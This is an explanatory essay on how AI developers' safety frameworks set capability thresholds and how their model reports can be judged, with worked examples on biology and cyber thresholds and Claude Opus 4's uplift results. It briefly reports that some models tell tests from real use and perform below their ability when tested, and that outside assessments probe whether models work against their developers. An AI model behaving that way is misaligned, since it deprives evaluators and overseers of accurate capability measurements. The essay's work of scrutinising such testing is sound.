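# Reporting quality under AI developers' own capability-threshold frameworks

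## What the frameworks and reports are, and what makes a report good

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for looking for catastrophic risks in its own models and responding to any it finds. Companies use different names for it, such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework. The main promise is usually that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will add protections before releasing it or, in the extreme case, stop developing it.

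With each major model, the company then publishes a model report on what its tests found and what protections it added. Most companies call this a system card or a model card. Because the company wrote the promise, ran most of the tests and judged the results, the model report is often the only way for anyone else to tell whether the company kept its promise.

### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tested models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic modeled the policy on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle pathogens. Each "AI safety level" described a set of model abilities and the security and release measures that a model with those abilities would need.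 The company promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its protections could handle. It defined catastrophic events as those on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Most products do not need a policy like this. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic explained the difference with an analogy to cars. If each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost, every new model would need a fresh inspection, and the inspectors would not know exactly what to look for.

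OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a trial version of its own framework before the end of 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to do the same. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework before the next summit in early 2025, define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point. The signatories also agreed to consider results from outside testers, but only "as appropriate", as quoted in *New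 voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

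### One model, from test to release

Suppose a company is about to finish an invented model called Heron, which is more capable than anything it has released before.

Long before Heron existed, the company wrote down a capability threshold: a description of an ability that, once a model has it, obliges the company to act. To get there it drew up a threat model, a plausible route from something an AI can do to mass harm. For Heron the threshold is the ability to give someone with ordinary scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. The company chose where to draw this line and can redraw it. This is nonetheless the step that outsiders see best, since the line stands in the published framework. (METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, so even this much is not universal.)

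Company staff run dangerous-capability evaluations during training and again before release. They cannot watch amateurs build a real weapon, so they instead ask the model expert-written questions about laboratory procedure, or run trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. The company picks the tests and runs most of them, sometimes with hired outside specialists. Outsiders later learn only about the tests the company chooses to describe.

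Heron's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. It might answer 40 per cent of questions correctly with one attempt at each, and 70 per cent with a search tool, a better prompt and ten attempts. This effort, called elicitation, is meant to find the most a model can do, because a determined misuser will make the effort too. Anthropic's 2023 definition therefore counted a model as dangerous if it already had the ability or could gain it through extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its training. The company decides how much effort is enough, and outsiders can judge that only from what the report includes about prompts, tools and attempts. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Even thorough elicitation may not reveal all a model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence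 by more than a hundred experts, warns that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested.

Someone then has to turn the scores into a finding. In the best case, the company set a passing score in advance and Heron falls short of it. This is a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold. Careful companies add a safety buffer, which means they act when a model is within a set margin below the threshold, because the tests are rough and abilities grow between rounds of testing. If Heron's results are inconclusive, the company may announce that it cannot rule the ability out and apply the stronger protections anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers made such precautionary classifications in 2025. This is a prudent way to decide on safeguards, but it leaves open whether the model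 has the ability. Later tests sometimes settle the question. OpenAI first said that its model Astra might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability, and in September 2026, after further tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* that the model had.

The people who make this judgement work for the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, company leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that framework.) Outsiders see the finding and the company's stated reasons for it, but they would probably not find out if the safety group disagreed with the leadership.

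The company can still release Heron after it crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes whether a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards from whether it is acceptable to deploy with them. So the company adds filters, monitors use, vets some customers and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. It then makes a second judgement, that these safeguards are enough. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for anyone else to validate such a decision before release. After release, outsiders can test the safeguards by attacking them.

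The model report comes last. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised an account of each significant model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses, and readers can still expect roughly that. Some companies also publish a risk report, a periodic argument about the overall risk from their models that isn't tied to a release. The company decides what goes into both kinds of report.

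### Five properties of a good report

Reporting quality has five parts, and a report can do well on one and badly on the next.

A report is complete if it covers every threshold in the framework and every test relevant to those thresholds, including the tests that went badly, and describes the conditions under which staff ran them. It is accurate if its contents are true. If the report on Heron gave correct scores for four biology tests but left out a fifth, on which Heron beat the experts, it would be accurate but would lead readers to underestimate Heron's biology capabilities.

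A report is timely if people have it while it can still affect what they do. A report that appears six weeks after Heron's launch is too late to inform the decision to launch, even if it is flawless.

Checkability is how far an outsider could confirm the findings from the methods, the data or access to the model. If the company writes that "an expert panel found no serious risk" but withholds the panel's findings, the statement may well be accurate, but the reader has to take it on trust. Reports by outside assessors can have the same problem. Apollo Research, which will examine some of OpenAI's models from within the company, has published its terms. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the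 gap limits what readers can assess. The arrangement is decent, but it can still produce a true conclusion that no reader can check.

The fifth property is that the conclusion follows from the evidence. A report on Heron could list every test, get every number right, come out on launch day and share its methods, but still conclude that the model offers novices no meaningful help even though it outscored specialists on most of the tests. The report would have to justify that conclusion, perhaps by arguing that written tests may miss the hands-on skill that laboratory work needs.

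Reporting quality matters more the closer a model is to the threshold. If the model is far below it, a sloppy report does little damage, because almost any change in method would leave the finding the same. Near the threshold, a seemingly minor choice, such as the number of attempts per question, can change the finding.

### Strict thresholds, strict reporting and safe models

The strictness of a company's framework, the quality of its reports and the safety of its models are separate matters, so a strict framework does not guarantee good reports or safe models.

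Even when "strict" describes only a threshold, it can mean two things. The threshold may be low, so that the company has to act on a fairly weak model, or it may be exact, leaving little to argue about. Anthropic set one of its 2023 thresholds at a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks testing whether a model could act on its own, which is exact but not necessarily low. A threshold of "meaningful" help to novices may be low, depending on what the company takes "meaningful" to mean.

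A reporting duty concerns what the company must tell other people, in what detail and by when. The level of a threshold doesn't determine how detailed the reporting is. A developer could adopt the lowest threshold in the industry and publish only one paragraph on how Heron performed against it, while a competitor could set a threshold that no model will reach for years and document every test in full, including the prompts. Neither the threshold nor the reporting duty makes Heron safe. The quality of a report is also separate from the safety of the model, so an excellent report can describe a model that nobody should release.

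A lower threshold is not in itself evidence of better reporting. It could even make reporting worse, since the company would have more findings that are damaging to admit. Much presumably depends on external enforcement, meaning an outside body's power to check a report and penalize the company if the report is false or missing.

### Why the reader knows less than the writer

The developer knows what data went into the model, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this stays private, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to find out, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They can test the released product, but this answers a different question. Thresholds generally concern what a model can do with its safeguards off, and the public meets it with the safeguards on. (Where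 a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can get further.)

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff may see saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. For threshold findings, what these assessments cover may matter more than how much access the groups have. The first round examines whether models might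 work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch it, so it does not directly check a finding that a model is below a biology threshold.

A knowledge gap does more harm because the developer has a stake in the answer. Most obviously, it benefits from a low finding, which spares it delay and costly safeguards. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this when the first framework came out. He told VentureBeat (*Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*) that a company that both releases and tests its models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy".

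A high finding can also benefit a company commercially. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical", the top level in its framework. In the same announcement, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026), OpenAI credited the model with helping to find 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The rating makes the model more attractive to buyers of security tools. None of this suggests that the rating is wrong, but readers cannot assume that a company admitting to a dangerous model is speaking against its own interest, so they have to ask for the evidence in this case too.

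### What kinds of evidence there are

No single source settles how good the reports are, and each kind of evidence suits a different question.

- The texts of the frameworks settle what a company promised and how exactly. Whether it kept the promise is another matter.
- Release records (the model reports themselves, with their dates) show what companies did when a biology or cyber result came close to a threshold.
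- Reviews by outsiders with more than public access can test whether a conclusion follows from its evidence, for the few models they cover.
- Scoring studies mark many reports against one checklist. They are good at finding omissions and poor at finding errors, since a grader who sees only the published text cannot tell a wrong number from a right one.
- Successive versions of the same framework reveal whether a company tightened or loosened its rules as its models approached them.
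- Theory and the history of other industries suggest what to expect when firms grade themselves against strict standards and nobody enforces them. How far the analogy carries is open to dispute.
- Comparisons between companies, and before and after reporting became a legal duty, come closest to showing cause and effect, but with few companies and many changes at once.
- Audits can answer two questions that are worth keeping apart. A compliance review checks whether the developer did what its framework requires. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, or a risk argument made under it, is good enough.

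## How the framework texts set capability triggers

A capability trigger is the condition under which a framework commits the company to act. It is the part of the commitment most open to dispute.

### Which texts apply

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI has described new practices in blog posts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for a broader approach that goes beyond the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds safety reviews between stages of development and "safety cases",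 structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

OpenAI has a second text, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. It classes a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two upper biology levels have nearly the same wording in both texts, although the harms they are meant to prevent differ greatly in size.

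Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set some of their triggers differently. The editions described here are version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Companies often revise these texts, so later editions may differ.

### From a scenario to a duty

A trigger links a threat scenario to a duty through a described ability, a measurable stand-in for it (such as a set of test questions), a safety buffer, a decision-maker and a consequence. The table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI define each of these. OpenAI has two levels in each area, High and Critical.

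| Step | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: scenario | Small groups or well-funded teams use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic results | High: more terror attacks with known agents. Critical: a new agent that could kill millions |
| Biology: capability | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons; or replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team needs for a novel weapon | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering cycle without a human |
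| Biology: consequence | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls and security; for novel weapons, extend them to more uses | High: safeguards before release, plus security controls. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cyber: scenario | None | High: many more attacks of existing kinds. Critical: one actor causes a catastrophe |
| Cyber: capability | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
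| Cyber: consequence | None | High: as for biology, plus safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. Critical: halt, as for biology |
| AI research: scenario | Progress becomes so fast that the other threats develop very quickly | New abilities and risks emerge faster than people can oversee them |
| AI research: capability | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
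| AI research: consequence | Advanced security, monitoring and alignment work; delay in certain competitive situations | High: security controls. Critical: halt, as for biology |
| All areas: stand-in | No preset tests; staff argue from the evidence in a risk report | Automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds", plus deeper studies |
| All areas: safety buffer | None of a stated size | None of a stated size; work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross |
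| All areas: decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the dangers in detail but are vague about how to measure them. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets scores in advance but does not include them in its framework.

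Anthropic's table has no row for cyber capabilities. Hacking ability could matter indirectly, because the AI research threshold belongs to a wider category that includes weapons development, and a separate row covers models that can sabotage their developer. But under version 3.4, no cyber result would by itself oblige Anthropic to act.

The consequences of reaching a threshold are also less firm than they look. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For biology, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI promises to halt at Critical, but only until it has specified safeguards that it considers suitable. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework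 before any model reached Critical. When it rated Astra Critical for cyber in September 2026, the update was still under way, and OpenAI described the required safeguards in the announcement instead.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that OpenAI mostly doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the text isn't much of a commitment. This seems right for the High level, where OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because two honest people could disagree about whether it had.

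### Safety buffers and alert levels

Anthropic's first policy set a safety buffer of about sixfold in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). A passing result was supposed to show that the company could scale a model up by that much before the model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough estimates, and it dropped the sixfold figure.

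Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a buffer tied to the testing schedule. The company runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold meant to be triggered early enough that a model won't reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company still has to forecast how much a model will improve before that round, a kind of forecast Anthropic found it could not make.

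OpenAI does not specify the size of its buffer. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives precautionary classification as the only example. OpenAI gave Astra a precautionary classification on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

This kind of buffer grows when the evidence is poor. The less precise a company's tests are, the further below the threshold a model must be before the company can stop treating it as dangerous. This gives the company a good reason to build better tests, but also a reason to accept weaker evidence as ruling an ability out.

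### Descriptions in words

Most thresholds describe an ability in words. At the Critical level for cyber, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human involvement. Testers could observe this directly by giving a model well-defended, up-to-date software to attack. If it returned working exploits, nobody could reasonably deny the ability, but people could still disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be.

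Biological capability triggers are harder to test, because testers cannot watch novices make a weapon. The company can decide what to infer from a milder test and how to interpret words like "significantly".

Anthropic uses footnotes to narrow its wording on novel weapons. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The model has to be able to replace a specialist of whom there are only, say, hundreds in the world. These details rule out some readings, but they don't specify what test score a model that could replace such a specialist would get.

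### Test scores

xAI went furthest toward numbers in 2025. It set out to keep its models' rate of answering restricted requests, including ones about biological weapons, below 1 in 20, and their rate of lying on a benchmark called MASK below 1 in 2. Anyone with the test set can see whether 6 per cent is more than 5 per cent, so there is little discretion left once the tests exist. But these scores show how the model behaves, and the thresholds in most frameworks concern what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. A model that could design a pandemic would pass, provided it usually declined to.

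OpenAI's indicative thresholds concern capability, but they don't by themselves determine whether a model has High or Critical capability. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability without further research. If it scores above them, the group can declare the capability threshold crossed or ask for more research, and the finding reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". This difference is partly justified, because a model that fails a simple hacking exercise could hardly take over a power grid, while one that passes may or may not be able to. Still, the group can accept a favourable score without further work and has good grounds to keep examining an unfavourable one.

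OpenAI has since proposed a much more general number. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of N pieces, it is

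$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gives each correct piece a probability of one tenth, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better.

Perplexity is attractive because it tracks general ability, so nobody has to write a new test for each danger. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Someone determined to misuse the model would let it reason, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss a large part of its usable ability.

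### Comparisons with existing tools

To judge whether a model helps novices, OpenAI uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a similar baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

A fixed 2021 baseline keeps the threshold from shifting with each new model, so small gains are counted together. If a company instead compared each model only with the one before, it might find each time that the new model gave novices only slightly more help. After ten models the total increase could be enormous, though no single comparison would have been alarming.

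A controlled trial would show that a model has crossed the threshold if novices using the model did much better than novices using the old tools. The company still has to decide how much better they must do. It also has to recreate the old tools, which is getting harder because ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI.

Meta's 2025 text based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. On the natural reading, this means comparing the model with whatever else exists at the time. A company could then clear a dangerous model because somebody else had already released an equally dangerous one.

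### Rates of research progress

For AI research, both companies look at the speed of progress. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for progress to double in speed. In the company's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Progress at double speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

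Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which no one can observe. The July 2026 revision considers a case in which research would have slowed to half its speed because the easy ideas had run out, but AI systems did enough work to keep the pace level. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, because the trend might continue. This choice is defensible, since the company wants to catch the start of runaway improvement. However, Anthropic could then report that the threshold has not been crossed even if AI is doing most of the research. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

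The other, more concrete way to cross the threshold is for the models to be able to replace the company's entire research staff for no more than about five times the cost. Outsiders still could not see the evidence, which would be inside the company.

OpenAI sets its Critical level at a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, with a new model generation taking perhaps four weeks. The company calls this a lagging indicator. At that pace, a developer that waited three months for confirmation would produce about three more generations of models in the meantime. OpenAI also gives a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but does not define it further. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures are even roughly comparable, a developer could be well past Anthropic's doubling and still far from OpenAI's Critical level.

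Although these thresholds are stated in numbers, developers still have discretion in deciding whether a model close to one has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What competitors do

Both companies' frameworks also include clauses that depend on their rivals. These clauses affect what a company must do after it crosses a capability threshold, but they don't determine whether it has crossed one.

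OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgment lets outsiders see when OpenAI invokes the clause. However, the Safety Advisory Group also weighs the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose how much this affected the decision.

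Anthropic's clauses contain its only explicit promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures match theirs.

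If Anthropic is about level with two competitors and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no lead and not all its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. This may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the policy does not cover, but that is only an intention, and nobody could show that the company had broken it. Applying the promises also requires facts about competitors that are mostly private, and Anthropic expects it will often lack them. A model that crossed only the biology threshold would not trigger either promise.

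Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. GovAI, an AI governance research group, accepts part of this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. For anyone checking compliance, the change means that the same model can create a duty to delay one month and none the next, even though its abilities are the same.

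### One score, two verdicts

If the company behind Heron, the invented model from the previous section, adopted OpenAI's High threshold for biology, it would have to design a test of whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help.

The governance framework gives some indication of what this level means. According to OpenAI, a model at this level provides information that is much like what a person would get from talking to an expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online, and allows successful troubleshooting. So the company recruits 400 people with basic scientific training. Half use Heron with its refusals switched off, and half use only tools from 2021. Each person writes a laboratory plan for growing a harmless microbe that is about as hard to handle as a dangerous one. Specialists who don't know which group a plan came from then mark it as workable or not.

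Of 200 plans, 40 are workable without Heron and 80 with it. This difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 29) is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Mara concludes that Heron has crossed the threshold. Twice as many novices produced a workable plan. If planning is what holds would-be attackers back, twice as many of them might succeed.

Tom concludes that Heron does not "enable" novices to make biological weapons. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release, and a written plan covers only part of that process. If a novice with a workable plan completes everything else one time in fifty, the overall chance of success rises from 0.4 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Tom considers four more successes in a thousand attempts too few to count as enabling, but Mara replies that the chance has still doubled.

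Mara and Tom agree on every number, so a bigger trial would not settle their disagreement. They interpret the threshold differently, and its wording supports both readings. Mara reads "meaningful" as a relative increase, while Tom reads it as an absolute one. Mara takes "enables" to mean that the help makes a difference, while Tom takes it to mean that the help is enough.

The company could have prevented the argument by announcing beforehand that a 50% or greater increase in workable plans would count as crossing the threshold. It would then have to defend the 50% figure, and nobody knows how success on paper translates into attacks. A precautionary classification would avoid part of the problem, because Tom can hardly claim that this trial rules the ability out. Heron would probably get the stronger safeguards, but the finding in the model report would still depend on whether Mara or Tom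 wrote it.

### Sixty-five criteria

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) measures how far twelve published frameworks fall short of ordinary risk management. It grades them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from principles used in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

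The twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice from across all twelve would score only 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies were weak in the same areas. They generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specify the capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

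Two of those gaps concern triggers directly. A numerical tolerance, such as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a thousand people, would provide a standard for judging a threshold. Mara and Tom could then ask whether 0.8 per cent per attempt was too high, if someone could estimate the number of attempts.

The low scores partly reflect the standard used. Aircraft manufacturers can quantify their risks because they have decades of failure data, but AI developers have no comparable record of AI-enabled pandemics. The scores also depend on graders' judgment. OpenAI's Critical level includes a promise to halt, which one grader might accept as a specified point for pausing and another might reject as too vague. The study is better evidence of what the texts omit than of how dangerous the omissions are, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

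### Should the line be a number?

In the notes on its 2024 revision, Anthropic argues against fixing tests in advance because they can miss new dangers or stop a model that is nowhere near the real danger. The best tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one. Anthropic had already had trouble with a fixed three-month testing interval, which led staff to put frequent evaluations ahead of good ones. It also technically broke its own policy when it took three extra days to improve a round of tests.

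xAI's limits illustrate another danger, which is that a company picks the thing that is easy to count. A precise threshold for the wrong quantity can be worse than a vague one for the right quantity, because it looks settled.

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that a company can set them before it sees the results. If it decides what "meaningful" means only afterward, it already knows which reading would delay a product, and even sincere people may find the convenient reading more persuasive. Even a rather arbitrary score, fixed before the test, would at least show when a company had changed its mind. Verbal thresholds also make the report hard to check, since a reader who disagrees with the finding can't point to a rule that the company broke. GovAI notes that Anthropic's newer risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and Anthropic accepts that developers may differ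 widely on what good risk assessment looks like.

Anthropic is probably right that the science can't yet support a score that automatically determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can still publish a score without being bound by it, though companies sometimes treat this limitation as a reason not to publish one. The developer could keep its threshold in words, announce before testing which score it would take as a sign of crossing, and explain why if it later decided otherwise. OpenAI already does part of this by setting indicative thresholds. Publishing the scores in advance might tempt someone to train a model to do badly on those tests, but the developer is best placed to do that and already knows the scores.

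## Release records: how biology and cyber results near a threshold were reported

Mara and Tom are invented, but people have had similar arguments about real models. An early one was about Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. People disagreed about Anthropic's 2023 threshold of 50 per cent on its list of autonomy tasks. In its May 2024 test results, the company called much the same score a "yellow line", which made it sound like a warning before the real limit.

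*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from October 2024, concluded that Anthropic had turned a threshold into a mere warning without admitting it. An Anthropic employee replied that only the terms differed. Inside the company, "yellow line" meant the score above which staff could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and "red line" meant the ability itself.

Another commenter reread the 2023 policy and mostly sided with the employee. The threshold covered a class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and the five listed tasks were only placeholders. Treating a score on those five as a warning therefore did not change Anthropic's policy. The critic apologized and withdrew the charge.

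The commenter also noticed that a model able to do exactly half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer out of five, and so of staying under the warning line. The apology didn't resolve this problem, although Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, which made the line easier to reach. This didn't affect the conclusion for Claude 3 Opus, which even the critic agreed was below the threshold. Still, it took several well-informed readers to work out what the line meant, even though both the policy and the results were public.

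### Claude Opus 4

A year later Anthropic had a model close to a biology threshold. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed protections known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include tighter security and separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 the policy's "first real test".

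The test closest to the threshold was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than with existing tools. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25 per cent (plus or minus 13 points) without Claude and 63 per cent (plus or minus 13) with Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. The company considered uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and uplift of 5 times or more a significant additional risk.

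Few developers had published human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with such a trial. Ho and Berg's review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), also mentions one for Meta's Llama 3.

Taken literally, 2.53 is below 2.8, so Opus 4 was in the acceptable range. But because the control group scored 25 per cent, the threshold was 70 per cent, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. If the control group had scored 22 per cent, the same plans would have put Opus 4 over the threshold. With so few participants, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

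Ho and Berg pointed out that the upper line, at five times 25 per cent, was 125 per cent. No model could have reached it unless the marking scheme allowed scores above 100 per cent, and Anthropic did not say whether it did. Anthropic's alternative, a raw gain of 0.8, seems to have the same flaw, since 25 plus 80 is 105. The company attributed the lines to its threat analysis but did not explain how it derived them or say when it set them, so the report alone cannot show that they came before the results.

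Anthropic's other tests of whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 pointed in different directions.

| Test | Line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, two sets | Below 50%: ability ruled out. Above 80%: ruled in | 83% on one set and 72% on the other, with up to five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above the line, as was the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | Better on 17 of 33 |
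| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | No complete success |
| Questions about laboratory research, four sets | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found substantially more risk at some steps toward a weapon, but also errors in its answers that would have caused many attackers to fail.

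Anthropic concluded that it was "unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards", which follows from the mixed results. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it added that it had not determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if it did not. Ho and Berg thought the industry's tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could exclude the possibility. They judged the decision to activate the safeguards largely justified.

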